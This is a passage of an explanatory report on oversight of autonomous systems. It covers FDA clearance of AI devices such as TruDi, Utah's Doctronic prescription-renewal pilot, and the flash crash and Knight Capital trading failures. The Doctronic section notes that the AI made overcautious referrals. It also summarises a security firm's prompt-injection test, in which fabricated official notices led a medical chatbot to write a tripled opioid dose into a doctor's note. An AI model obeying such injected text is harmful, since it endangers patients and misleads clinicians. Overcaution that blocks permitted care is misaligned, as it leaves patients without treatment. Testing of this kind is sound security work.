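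Publicity should affect reports of injuries less than reports of malfunctions, because a stroke is hard to overlook. Reported injuries rose from one before the change to at least 10 after it. If neither the risk nor the reporting changed, and surgeons did equally many operations in each period, chance would put at least 10 of 11 injuries in the later period only about 0.6% of the time. If they did five times as many operations after the change, it would happen about 43% of the time. Whether the increase suggests a higher risk therefore depends on how many operations surgeons did in each period, which nobody has published.

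The FDA cautions that these reports often lack detail, that several can describe the same incident, and that they can't be used alone to place blame. A report about a device on the FDA's list of AI products also doesn't necessarily concern the AI. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports about listed devices between 2021 and October 2025, and at least 115 of them, about 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. One complaint about Sonio Detect, which analyses prenatal ultrasounds, blamed the algorithm directly, alleging that it attached the wrong labels to fetal structures. That report mentioned no injury, and the software's owner said it indicated no safety issue.

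The reports can also undercount injuries involving the device, because surgeons don't report everything and a surgeon who never learns that the icon was wrong may attribute an injury to difficult anatomy. The TruDi reports are a good reason to investigate, but they are weak evidence that the operation became more dangerous and weaker evidence that machine learning was the reason.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

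The most useful missing figure is the number of operations performed with each software version, which the manufacturer could estimate from its sales and service records. With that figure, researchers could compare injury rates before and after the update, and against rival systems in the same years. They could also compare operations with TruSeg and TruPath switched on and off, but they would have to allow for the difficulty of each case. If surgeons use the AI mainly for difficult anatomy, injury rates could be higher with it switched on even if it makes those operations safer.

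To explain a single injury, investigators would want the scan, TruSeg's labels, and the positions displayed during the operation. They could then check whether the labels were wrong, the displayed positions were wrong, or both were right and the surgeon's hand slipped. Some of these records may no longer exist. The FDA summary for TruDi's third version, also on Innolitics, lists the archiving of patient data as a function that version 2 did not support. The agency cleared the third version in July 2023, after both operations in the lawsuits.

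A randomised trial would provide the clearest evidence about injuries, but it would have to be very large. Assuming that one operation in 1,000 causes a serious injury, a trial would need roughly 23,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. Testing the components is much cheaper. Specialists could label a few hundred scans by hand and count how often TruSeg marked an artery in a different position.

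### Clearance without patient outcomes

US rules did not require a trial of that kind. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. TruDi's third version qualified by comparison with the second, based on bench tests and simulated use. Clinical data was not necessary, according to the FDA summary. The second version had qualified by comparison with two older navigation systems, also without clinical data.

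*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez et al., 2026) measured how common this is. The review, published in PLOS Digital Health, covered every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. The reviewers looked for trial registrations linked from the FDA's pages and searched for publications.

| Evidence found | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
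|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes | 3 | 0.2% |

A trial counted as having a patient-centred outcome if its main measure was something like death, stroke, readmission or quality of life. Most of the 34 trials measured diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in. The definition is strict enough that the insulin-pump trials that measured time in the target glucose range would probably fail it, though few doctors would call those trials worthless. For software that only measures the size of an organ on a scan, accuracy may be the right thing to test. The method will also have missed studies that the FDA's pages don't link to.

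Even so, a generous correction would leave most of the 1,357 devices without such evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a separate study using the FDA's own summaries, also found limited evidence. It looked at 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and found study details for 368, of which six reported a randomised trial. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that missing public evidence doesn't prove poor oversight, since the FDA also monitors devices after clearance. But that monitoring relies partly on adverse-event reports, and the TruDi case shows that such reports can establish little without a count of operations.

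Recalls are stronger evidence than reports because a recall usually means the company accepts there is a problem. Reuters describes research from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale that linked 60 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the figure for all devices authorised under similar rules. These early recalls are consistent with devices entering use with problems that testing might have caught.

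### Who should answer for an error

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how it should regulate medical devices built on generative AI, meaning models that produce new text or images. As Acclarent describes them, TruSeg and TruPath produce neither, but the consultation deals with the same problem of software influencing someone else's decision. Reuters reported that the FDA unit in charge, the Digital Health Center of Excellence, had lost about a third of its roughly 30 staff in the previous year's government cuts. The health department says the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting AI specialists.

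The FDA's discussion paper sorts devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. A tool that explains a test result would rank low on independence, and a chatbot that renews prescriptions would rank high. The paper also notes that an instruction is still an instruction when "talk to your doctor" is added to it.

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes but wants objective criteria for placing a device on them. It fears that companies will otherwise design products to fall just inside a more lightly regulated category. It also argues that the FDA should consider whether a qualified person reviews an output before it affects care. This is reasonable if the reviewer catches errors, which a regulator could test by planting wrong outputs, as Hsu and colleagues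 suggest for banks.

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports in *GenAI* that there were more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. The AMA, the main US doctors' association, has called for oversight in proportion to risk. Responsibility for errors is one of the points in dispute. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that hospitals' and doctors' groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these tools, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

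Providers benefit from that position, but the argument for it is good. A developer can test a model on thousands of scans and fix it for every hospital at once, while a surgeon sees only its output on a screen. The case for holding doctors responsible is that they choose the tool, know the patient and can refuse the advice. The 2021 recall of TruDi's suction instruments warned of harm "if the surgeon does not detect the accuracy error", wording that assumes the surgeon is responsible.

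A doctor's responsibility for a navigation error should depend on whether the doctor could have noticed it. A surgeon who can see through the endoscope that the icon is in the wrong place, and carries on anyway, has also made a mistake. But surgeons use navigation largely because they can't see what lies behind the bone, and there they have little to check the icon against. For those errors, only the developer could have found the fault before the operation.

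## Utah's AI prescription renewals

In January 2026 Utah became the first US state to let an AI system legally take part in decisions to renew prescriptions. The system was built by Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. Utah residents can pay $4 to ask it to renew any of about 190 drugs. It is eventually meant to send renewals to pharmacies without a doctor's approval, and the Utah Department of Commerce already called it "autonomous AI" in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). But doctors have had to approve renewals for most or all of the pilot so far, so the published results mainly cover renewals that the software proposed and a doctor then decided on.

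State law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. Utah exempted Doctronic from this rule through a "regulatory sandbox", a programme in which officials suspend certain rules while a company tests a product.

### From request to renewal

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed contract despite its title, sets out how a patient would get, for example, another 90 days of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug. The patient opens an account and proves their identity through an outside firm, which stops one person from collecting refills under several names. They then upload a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. Software reads the drug, the dose and the name, and the patient can't proceed if the software can't match them.

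Next, the system searches Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. If a doctor has since doubled the dose, the request goes to a clinician licensed in Utah. Otherwise the chatbot asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, and whether the patient has had side effects, new illnesses or any blood tests required for the drug. It also asks about allergies and checks the patient's other medicines for dangerous combinations.

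The system compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a human at any point. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can send it back to a Doctronic doctor. After a limited number of renewals, patients have to see a clinician.

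A second language model reviews every conversation for errors. It may catch a drug interaction the first missed, but it reads the same conversation, so it can't detect an illness the patient forgot to mention.

### Missing medical records

Pharmacy records show which drugs a patient collected, but not why a doctor might now want to stop one. In a policy memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) says a full medical record could add kidney and liver test results, blood-pressure trends, a recent pregnancy, or a note that a specialist told the patient to stop the drug. The office concedes that such gaps matter most in chronic disease care, which the pilot is meant to serve.

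The main defence of the pilot is that ordinary renewals often rest on no better information. Covering doctors process queues of refill requests with little review of each one, telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen, and Utah pharmacists can dispense an emergency refill without asking the prescriber. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so strictly requiring records could exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free telehealth appointment, and note the reason if they refuse both.

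This is a fair reply to anyone who compares the AI with an ideal doctor, but the memo also relies on two safeguards that are weaker than they look. The first is that a doctor approves every renewal, but this applies only in phase one of the pilot, which is temporary by design. The second is a drug list that the office says excludes drugs needing routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memo asks for up-to-date blood tests before the system renews certain blood thinners, and for a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

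Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) gives two more examples from the list, levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid and sacubitril-valsartan for heart failure. It also quotes researchers who wrote in JAMA Internal Medicine that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." A patient whose kidneys are failing without symptoms can answer every question honestly and still get a renewal that a blood test would have stopped.

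### The drug list

The agreement names 192 drugs, including statins, inhalers, contraceptives, antidepressants, metformin for diabetes, and several products that Americans can buy without a prescription, such as ibuprofen and melatonin. It excludes injectables, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled drugs such as opioids.

Some drugs on the list can do serious harm. Apixaban and rivaroxaban prevent clots but can make a stomach ulcer bleed dangerously. Glipizide and glimepiride, for type 2 diabetes, can cause dangerously low blood glucose, as insulin can.

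After members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards criticised the list, the AI office proposed in its May memo to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats. It also proposed that Doctronic ask patients on blood thinners about bruising, bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery, and refer anyone who answered yes. Patients on blood thinners would get only 30 days' supply at first and would have to see a doctor after about 90 days. By July several drugs had come off the list, including one for irregular heartbeats, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press report.

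A list of permitted drugs can be a hard limit. The questions about bleeding protect less because they depend on the patient's answers. Someone who wants a quick refill may play down a nosebleed, though they could do that with a doctor too.

### Three phases of human review

The agreement removes human approval in stages.

| Phase | Patients covered | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before a prescription reaches the pharmacy |
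| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals each month, plus a quarterly analysis of referred cases |

Reviewing decisions afterward is more useful for prescription renewals than it would be for an insulin pump. A doctor who finds a bad renewal the next day can phone the patient, and a day of taking the wrong blood-pressure tablet will usually do little damage. This protection drops sharply in phase three. If the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten are dangerous, a random sample of 50 to 100 renewals would have only a 40% to 65% chance of including at least one of the dangerous ones.

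The state says Doctronic must show consistent safety in phase one before phase two begins. The agreement specifies what the company must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no pass mark.

The pilot appears to still be in phase one. The latest clear confirmation is Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published about seven months after the launch, which quotes Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle as saying doctors were still "in the loop". In July the company had told the Associated Press it expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

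Doctronic received 2,317 requests between January and September, according to Nonalgorithmic, which cites company data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the radio station KUER published. Nonalgorithmic describes the phase one threshold as 250 requests in each group of medicines, not 250 patients altogether. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, phase one would need 2,250 reviewed requests, spread evenly across the classes, and the less common classes would take much longer than the rest to reach 250. Some groups could move to phase two before others.

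Accounts of phase two also differ. Fierce Healthcare describes a check on 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review all of them. The difference matters for safety because phase two is the first period without prior approval, and under a 10% check, nine in ten bad renewals would go unreviewed.

The agreement was to last 12 months from its signing in late October 2025, with one possible extension. The state has presumably extended it, since Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the pilot as still running on 1 December 2026.

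### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, for example because the patient needed new blood tests. The table converts the percentages into outcomes per 1,000 cases.

| Outcome | Share | Per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal | 72% of all cases | 720 |
| First doctor agrees | 91% of recommendations | 655 |
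| First or second doctor agrees | 97% of recommendations | 698 |
| Neither doctor agrees | 3% of recommendations | 22 |
| AI refers the case | 28% of all cases | 280 |
| Doctor finds the referral overly cautious | 31% of referrals | 87 |

Neither Fierce Healthcare's account nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If doctors had reviewed 100 recommendations, 91% agreement would be consistent with a true rate of about 84% to 95%. With 500, the range would be 88% to 93%.

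The 72% also seems inconsistent with the later data, in which the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or under 26%. The two figures probably measure different things. Someone who gives up at the identity check has made a request but may never have a case for a doctor to review.

Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors, but the first doctor to review each recommendation agreed only 91% of the time. A second doctor reviewed a recommendation only if the first had wanted more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also checked the approved recommendations, they would probably have objected to some.

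Second doctors upheld about a third of the objections. If doctors had objected to 9% of renewals at random, second doctors would have upheld only about 9% of those objections. This suggests that some of the AI's recommendations had a problem that two doctors could see.

Doctronic's own doctors reviewed the AI's decisions, and the company needs good results to move to the next phase. The state has also agreed not to discipline company doctors merely for being the named prescriber on AI renewals. This doesn't mean the doctors reviewed carelessly, and they did reject some of the AI's decisions. But they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, the doctor might also approve the renewal, and the case would count as agreement.

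An independent review by ten volunteer clinicians is under way. It would be most informative if they saw AI renewals mixed with renewals by ordinary doctors and didn't know which were which. Without that comparison, an objection rate of 9% could be better or worse than normal medical practice.

There was even less evidence before the launch. Doctronic's scientists had compared the AI with clinicians on 500 telehealth consultations, and its leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of them. But the study tested diagnosis and treatment plans for urgent complaints, not prescription renewals. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that Utah should have demanded data on refills before Doctronic went live.

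### The rule of three

Phase one was to cover 250 patients. Even if doctors found no harmful error in any of those cases, the true rate could be well above zero. If each renewal has a probability p of being harmful and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harmful renewal among n is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the solution to

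(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is approximately p = 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 250 clean cases, the upper limit is 3/250, or 1.2%. A service with that error rate that handled 100,000 renewals a year would make 1,200 harmful ones.

If the 1,000 patients in phase two also had a clean record, the limit would fall to 0.24%. Showing that fewer than one renewal in 10,000 is harmful would take 30,000 clean cases. These limits also apply only to the average renewal. Spread over 192 drugs, 250 cases average little more than one per drug, so they might include only a few patients on blood thinners, and the overall figure would be almost no guide to the risk for those patients.

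Doctronic's record isn't as clean as the rule requires. According to Nonalgorithmic, reviewers flagged 13 renewals for safety concerns in which both doctors disagreed with the AI. If those came from the fewer than 600 renewals that the AI completed, the rate is at least 2.2%, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 1.2% to 3.7%. A safety concern is not necessarily an injury, and in the pilot's first months the state reported that the disagreements carried between no risk and "minor-to-moderate" risk. The share of AI renewals that would have hurt someone may therefore be much lower than 2.2%, but the 13 flags give little reason to assume it is zero.

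The company also reports no adverse events. As long as a doctor must approve every renewal, this is evidence about the AI and the doctor together. It doesn't show what would have happened without the doctor, who may have stopped the dangerous cases. Some harm would also take months to appear. Doctronic has to report only the injuries it becomes aware of, and a patient hospitalized with bleeding may never think to tell the company that renewed the tablets.

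Changes to the system weaken the evidence further. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it now refers to doctors unnecessarily. These made up 87 of every 1,000 cases, so approving more of them would help patients. But the AI can't identify unnecessary referrals in advance, so a looser threshold will probably also approve some of the other 193 referrals per 1,000. Safety figures from the cautious version won't apply to the new one. The AI office said it was not rushing to reduce the overcaution, which is sensible while the numbers are this small.

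### Mindgard's attack on the public chatbot

The review data come from patients who mostly want the right drug. Mindgard, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, instead tried to deceive Doctronic's public chatbot. Its researchers gave the chatbot fabricated official notices, a form of prompt injection, and got it to put a tripled opioid dose in a note for a doctor.

The reply was that Mindgard had not tested the system in the Utah pilot, and that the pilot cannot prescribe controlled drugs. About three months after launch, the state acknowledged that an outside test had found potential vulnerabilities, in a status page titled *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. It judged that the pilot's safeguards greatly limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users" and said hard stops prevent unauthorised dispensing of controlled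 drugs.

The point about opioids is strong because opioids are not on the permitted list, and the pilot only renews existing prescriptions, so a tripled dose should also conflict with the pharmacy record. A manipulated model can't bypass the limits on drugs and doses if ordinary software enforces them. The limits are much weaker if they are only instructions to the model, because Mindgard's test was about overriding instructions. It is unclear from the state's page which kind they are.

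The fact that Mindgard tested a different system is less reassuring. Prompt injection is a general weakness of language models, so its success against one Doctronic chatbot is a reason to test the other. "Typical users" are also the wrong group to consider when judging security, since attackers don't behave like them. An attacker could still target the drugs that the pilot allows, but these have little resale value compared with opioids, and a patient who tricks the system into renewing a blood thinner mainly endangers themselves. This makes attacks less likely than they would be on a bank.

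In Mindgard's test, a doctor would still have had to act on the false note. But the note looks like routine clinical paperwork, so a busy doctor might trust it. Doctronic could measure how often this happens by using the planted-error test that Hsu and colleagues propose for banks. An independent security test of the pilot's own software, covering drugs on the permitted list, would show whether it can be manipulated too.

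### The medical board's letter

Members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board, a group of clinicians that advises the state on medical licensing, learned of the pilot only after it was live, although the state and Doctronic had signed the agreement about ten weeks before the public launch. In a letter dated 20 April, 11 of the board's 14 members recommended that the state suspend the programme immediately. The board objected that nobody had consulted it. It also argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement about dose, side effects and drug interactions, and that without one patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026).

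The state refused the next day. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a doctor was approving every renewal, so the programme was already "operating safely at the standard of care". Officials invited the board to review data and future proposals, but noted that its role was advisory. They also complained that the members should have agreed on the letter in a public meeting.

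Refusing to suspend the pilot was reasonable for phase one. A doctor approved each renewal, so the pilot was not very different from existing telehealth services, and suspending it would have stopped the collection of the data needed to judge it. But the board objected mainly to renewals without a clinician, and phase one doesn't address that objection. To answer it, the state would need evidence that the AI makes the judgements the board described, or that patients don't need those judgements at every renewal.

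The state medical licensing board had the stronger case on whether it should have been consulted. The agreement promises to share the results of performance tests with the board, so the parties evidently considered its opinion relevant. The pilot's oversight board had five members, all AI specialists and none of them doctors. Alan Smith, the licensing board's chair, told the Associated Press that its members had in effect been told they had no say.

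Some supporters of medical AI, including Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes laws to license AI medical services, attribute the opposition to economic interests and worries about jobs. Doctors could lose work if software takes over renewals. But the state's experts accepted the safety argument about flecainide, and doctors' financial interests don't determine whether an argument about bleeding risk is correct.

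The AI office later set up a joint working group with the board. The critics did not get the suspension they wanted, but their objections contributed to a shorter drug list and stricter proposals for blood thinners, steroids and diuretics.

### The FDA's hands-off approach

Utah can suspend only its own rules, and under the agreement Doctronic remains subject to federal law and must obtain any federal permits it needs. The FDA regulates medical devices, and some experts think software that decides whether a patient gets a drug is a medical device. Doctronic's executives regard their system as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission.

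The FDA has not authorised any AI chatbot. In July a spokesperson said the agency was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central, and the Associated Press reported that the agency plans a hands-off approach under the current administration. But in its August consultation, the FDA ranked a chatbot that renews prescriptions high on independence, so it may still set requirements for systems like Doctronic's.

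For now, each state decides how much evidence to require. Texas and Wyoming also waive rules for AI companies, and Doctronic has talked to regulators in Arizona. A state can learn from another's trial, but a company can start wherever the requirements are lightest. Bressman compared the situation to American medicine in the early 20th century, before national standards for training and licensing.

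### Expansion in October 2026

Utah expanded the programme before Doctronic had publicly completed its first phase. On 5 October the state announced outside evaluators and new pilots for prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). The state's partners now include its two best-known health systems, University of Utah Health and Intermountain Health (KPCW, 2026, *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes*). *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August. Three of the new pilots could eventually provide care plans and drugs without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

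The Nolla pilot goes further than Doctronic's, because its AI can write a patient's first prescription for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review. An AI renewing a prescription only has to notice if something has changed since a clinician examined the patient and chose the drug, while an AI writing a first prescription has to make the original judgement. Even if Doctronic's results hold up, they therefore give little support to Nolla's pilot.

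In her JAMA Health Forum commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), Michelle Mello of Stanford University had anticipated this kind of growth. TechTarget reports that she warned of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted AI system without the scrutiny it faced at the start. She also found the contract unclear about who is responsible for an injury. The agreement preserves patients' legal remedies, but Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the AI office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the cap for pilot renewals.

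On 24 November the office posted a draft law for the 2027 legislative session. As Nonalgorithmic explains, human review would count as meaningful only if a licensed clinician evaluated the specific output before it reached the patient, with enough time and information to judge it. Checking afterwards or checking only a sample would not count. By that standard, only phase one of Doctronic's pilot has meaningful review. Systems that act without meaningful review could still operate under a sandbox agreement, but no agreement could waive malpractice liability. Patients could sue whoever controls the system as they would sue a doctor.

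## Automated share trading: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

The two best-documented failures of automated share trading involved programs that followed fixed rules written by people, not AI. The programs still count as autonomous agents because nobody approved the individual trades. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and rebounded within about half an hour. On 1 August 2012, software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unwanted orders and cost the firm more than $460 million.

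Both cases still matter for AI traders. A language model that buys shares sends its orders through the same kinds of broker and exchange, and the main limits on those orders date from around the time of the two failures. The flash crash also showed that a market can fail even when most of the programs trading in it work as designed. Central banks now worry that many AI traders built on the same few models could cause a similar failure.

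### The flash crash

The market was already weak that afternoon. In *Crash Cart*, Bart Chilton (2010), then a member of the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), describes worsening economic news from Europe, heavy and volatile trading, and sellers struggling to find buyers.

At 2:32 pm in New York, an investment firm began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. E-minis are futures that track the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies. The firm could have negotiated a single large sale or had a trader manage the selling. Instead, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, it used a program that sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

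The rule was

contracts to sell this minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the last minute

High volume usually means there are plenty of buyers, but it can also mean that traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. If 40,000 contracts changed hands in the last minute, the program sells 3,600. If traders then resell to one another and volume doubles to 80,000, it sells 7,200, although no new buyer has arrived. The whole sale took about 20 minutes. The same firm had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, according to the joint report published in September 2010 by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator.

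Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and avoid holding much for long. Once they had bought as much as they wanted, they began selling too, mostly to each other. In the 14 seconds starting at 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200. By then, offers to buy E-minis had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. The price dropped more than 5% in four and a half minutes.

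Arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets, bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies dropped nearly 1,000 points in minutes, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Many firms' programs stopped trading when prices moved so fast, and some sell orders were then filled at the only offers to buy that were left, which were as low as one cent. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from those a few minutes earlier. The exchanges cancelled these trades, but sales at half the earlier price stood.

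At 2:45:28 pm an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover even though the large seller's program kept selling until about 2:51. By 3 pm most shares were trading at sensible prices again.

### The dispute over causes

CME, the exchange that runs the E-mini market, objected to the focus on a single seller, saying that the seller's program made more than half of its sales after the low point, while prices were rising. A later study by the economist Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. On that evidence they did not start the crash, but the same trading pattern did more harm once other buyers had left.

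In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with spoofing, which means placing orders while intending to cancel them before anyone can accept. False offers to sell make supply look larger than it is and push the price down. The CFTC said that Sarao's orders at times made up more than a fifth of all offers to sell E-minis on the day of the flash crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016 to spoofing and wire fraud, and a judge later sentenced him to a year of home confinement.

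Sarao's conviction doesn't establish that he caused the crash. He had switched off his main spoofing program a few minutes before the steepest part of the fall, and he had used similar methods on many days when nothing unusual happened. He may have helped weaken the market before the large sale. If he did, the crash was partly a security failure, because false orders mislead trading programs as fake news misleads a language model. Chilton's view that there was "no one culprit" fits this evidence better than any account that blames one trader.

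### Knight Capital's old code

Knight's failure had a much clearer cause, which the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes. Knight agreed to the settlement without admitting or denying the findings. The firm handled about 10% of trading in listed US shares. Its routing program, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges.

The router had once included a function called Power Peg, which counted the shares bought for a customer's order and stopped when the order was filled. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to an earlier part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. If switched back on, Power Peg would now keep buying shares after an order was filled.

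In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading service at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg, a yes-or-no marker on an order. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the technician's work.

When the market opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same flag started Power Peg, which kept sending small orders to the exchanges for every customer order it received. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customer orders were complete, but the router never received that information. The router made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders.

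Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened at 9:30 am. From about 8:01 am, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account that Knight used for unmatched trades. But the monitoring screen did not display the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when volume was high. Engineers looked for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and Power Peg then started on those too.

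### More than $10 million a minute

Spread over 45 minutes, the loss comes to

$460 million / 45 = about $10.2 million per minute

or about $170,000 per second. This average simplifies the timing, since part of the loss came from closing the positions afterwards. The average trade lost only about $115, so a person looking at one trade might have seen nothing alarming. The damage came from making nearly 1,500 of them every second.

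Knight had a $2 million cap on its account for unmatched trades, which could have prevented nearly all of the loss if it had been connected to anything that could stop orders. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing $3.15 billion of others, having sold shares it didn't have. If these positions grew steadily, they passed $2 million within the first second. Enforcing a cap that low might have stopped normal business too often, because the account also held positions from other sources. But an enforced cap of $100 million would have stopped the router after about 41 seconds. At the same rate of loss, this would have cost Knight about $7 million.

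Knight also had a warning the year before, in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote real prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it did not ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders too.

The losses pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and the next year it merged with a rival. The firm and its owners bore most of the cost. Knight's orders also moved prices, so some other traders paid more or received less than they should have, while others gained.

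### Pre-trade limits, price bands and halts

The SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in November 2010, was already in force when Knight failed. It requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders before sending them. Their systems must block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and must be designed to catch apparent duplicates and orders whose price or size looks wrong. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

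Knight had such checks earlier in its system, but its router created the bad orders after those checks. One price check did cover the router's orders, but not when customers had placed the original orders before the market opened, as they had with these 212. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, the first that the SEC (2013) brought under the rule. A rule that requires hard limits is much weaker than the limits themselves, and the SEC discovered the gap only after Knight had lost the money.

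Two other safeguards are based on market prices instead of one firm's orders. The first, Limit Up-Limit Down, sets price bands for individual stocks on US exchanges. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes the version for large stocks, in which the price can't move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. The second safeguard halts the whole market when the S&P 500 falls too far below the previous day's close. A 7% fall stops all share trading for 15 minutes unless it happens late in the day, and a 20% fall ends trading until the next day.

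| Safeguard | Large deliberate sale (2010) | Runaway router (Knight) | Many agents selling together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker's limits before a trade | Unlikely to stop it if the seller can afford the trade | Should stop it within seconds | Unlikely to help, as each account may be within its limits |
| Price bands on single stocks | Prevent absurd prices, but don't stop a sale of futures | Pause only the stocks that move quickly | Can miss a fall spread over several minutes |
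| Market-wide halt | Would stop share trading at a 7% fall | Unlikely to help, as purchases and sales nearly balance | Helps only if the whole index falls |

The Market Access Rule would not have covered the 2010 sale, because it applies to securities, not futures. The market-wide trading halts of the time did not stop the fall either, because they required a drop of at least 10%. At its low, the S&P 500 was about 8.6% below the previous close, which would have halted share trading under today's lower threshold.

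European rules also require a "kill" function that lets a firm cancel all its unfilled orders, which would have helped at Knight. Knight had no clear procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so its staff tried to repair the router while it kept trading. AI trading software often has even less protection. Wang and Saxena examined the code of seven academic trading agents and found that none had code outside the language model to enforce a limit on losses or positions. A broker's checks would still apply to such an agent, but they might allow it to lose everything in its account.

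### Whether AI traders act alike

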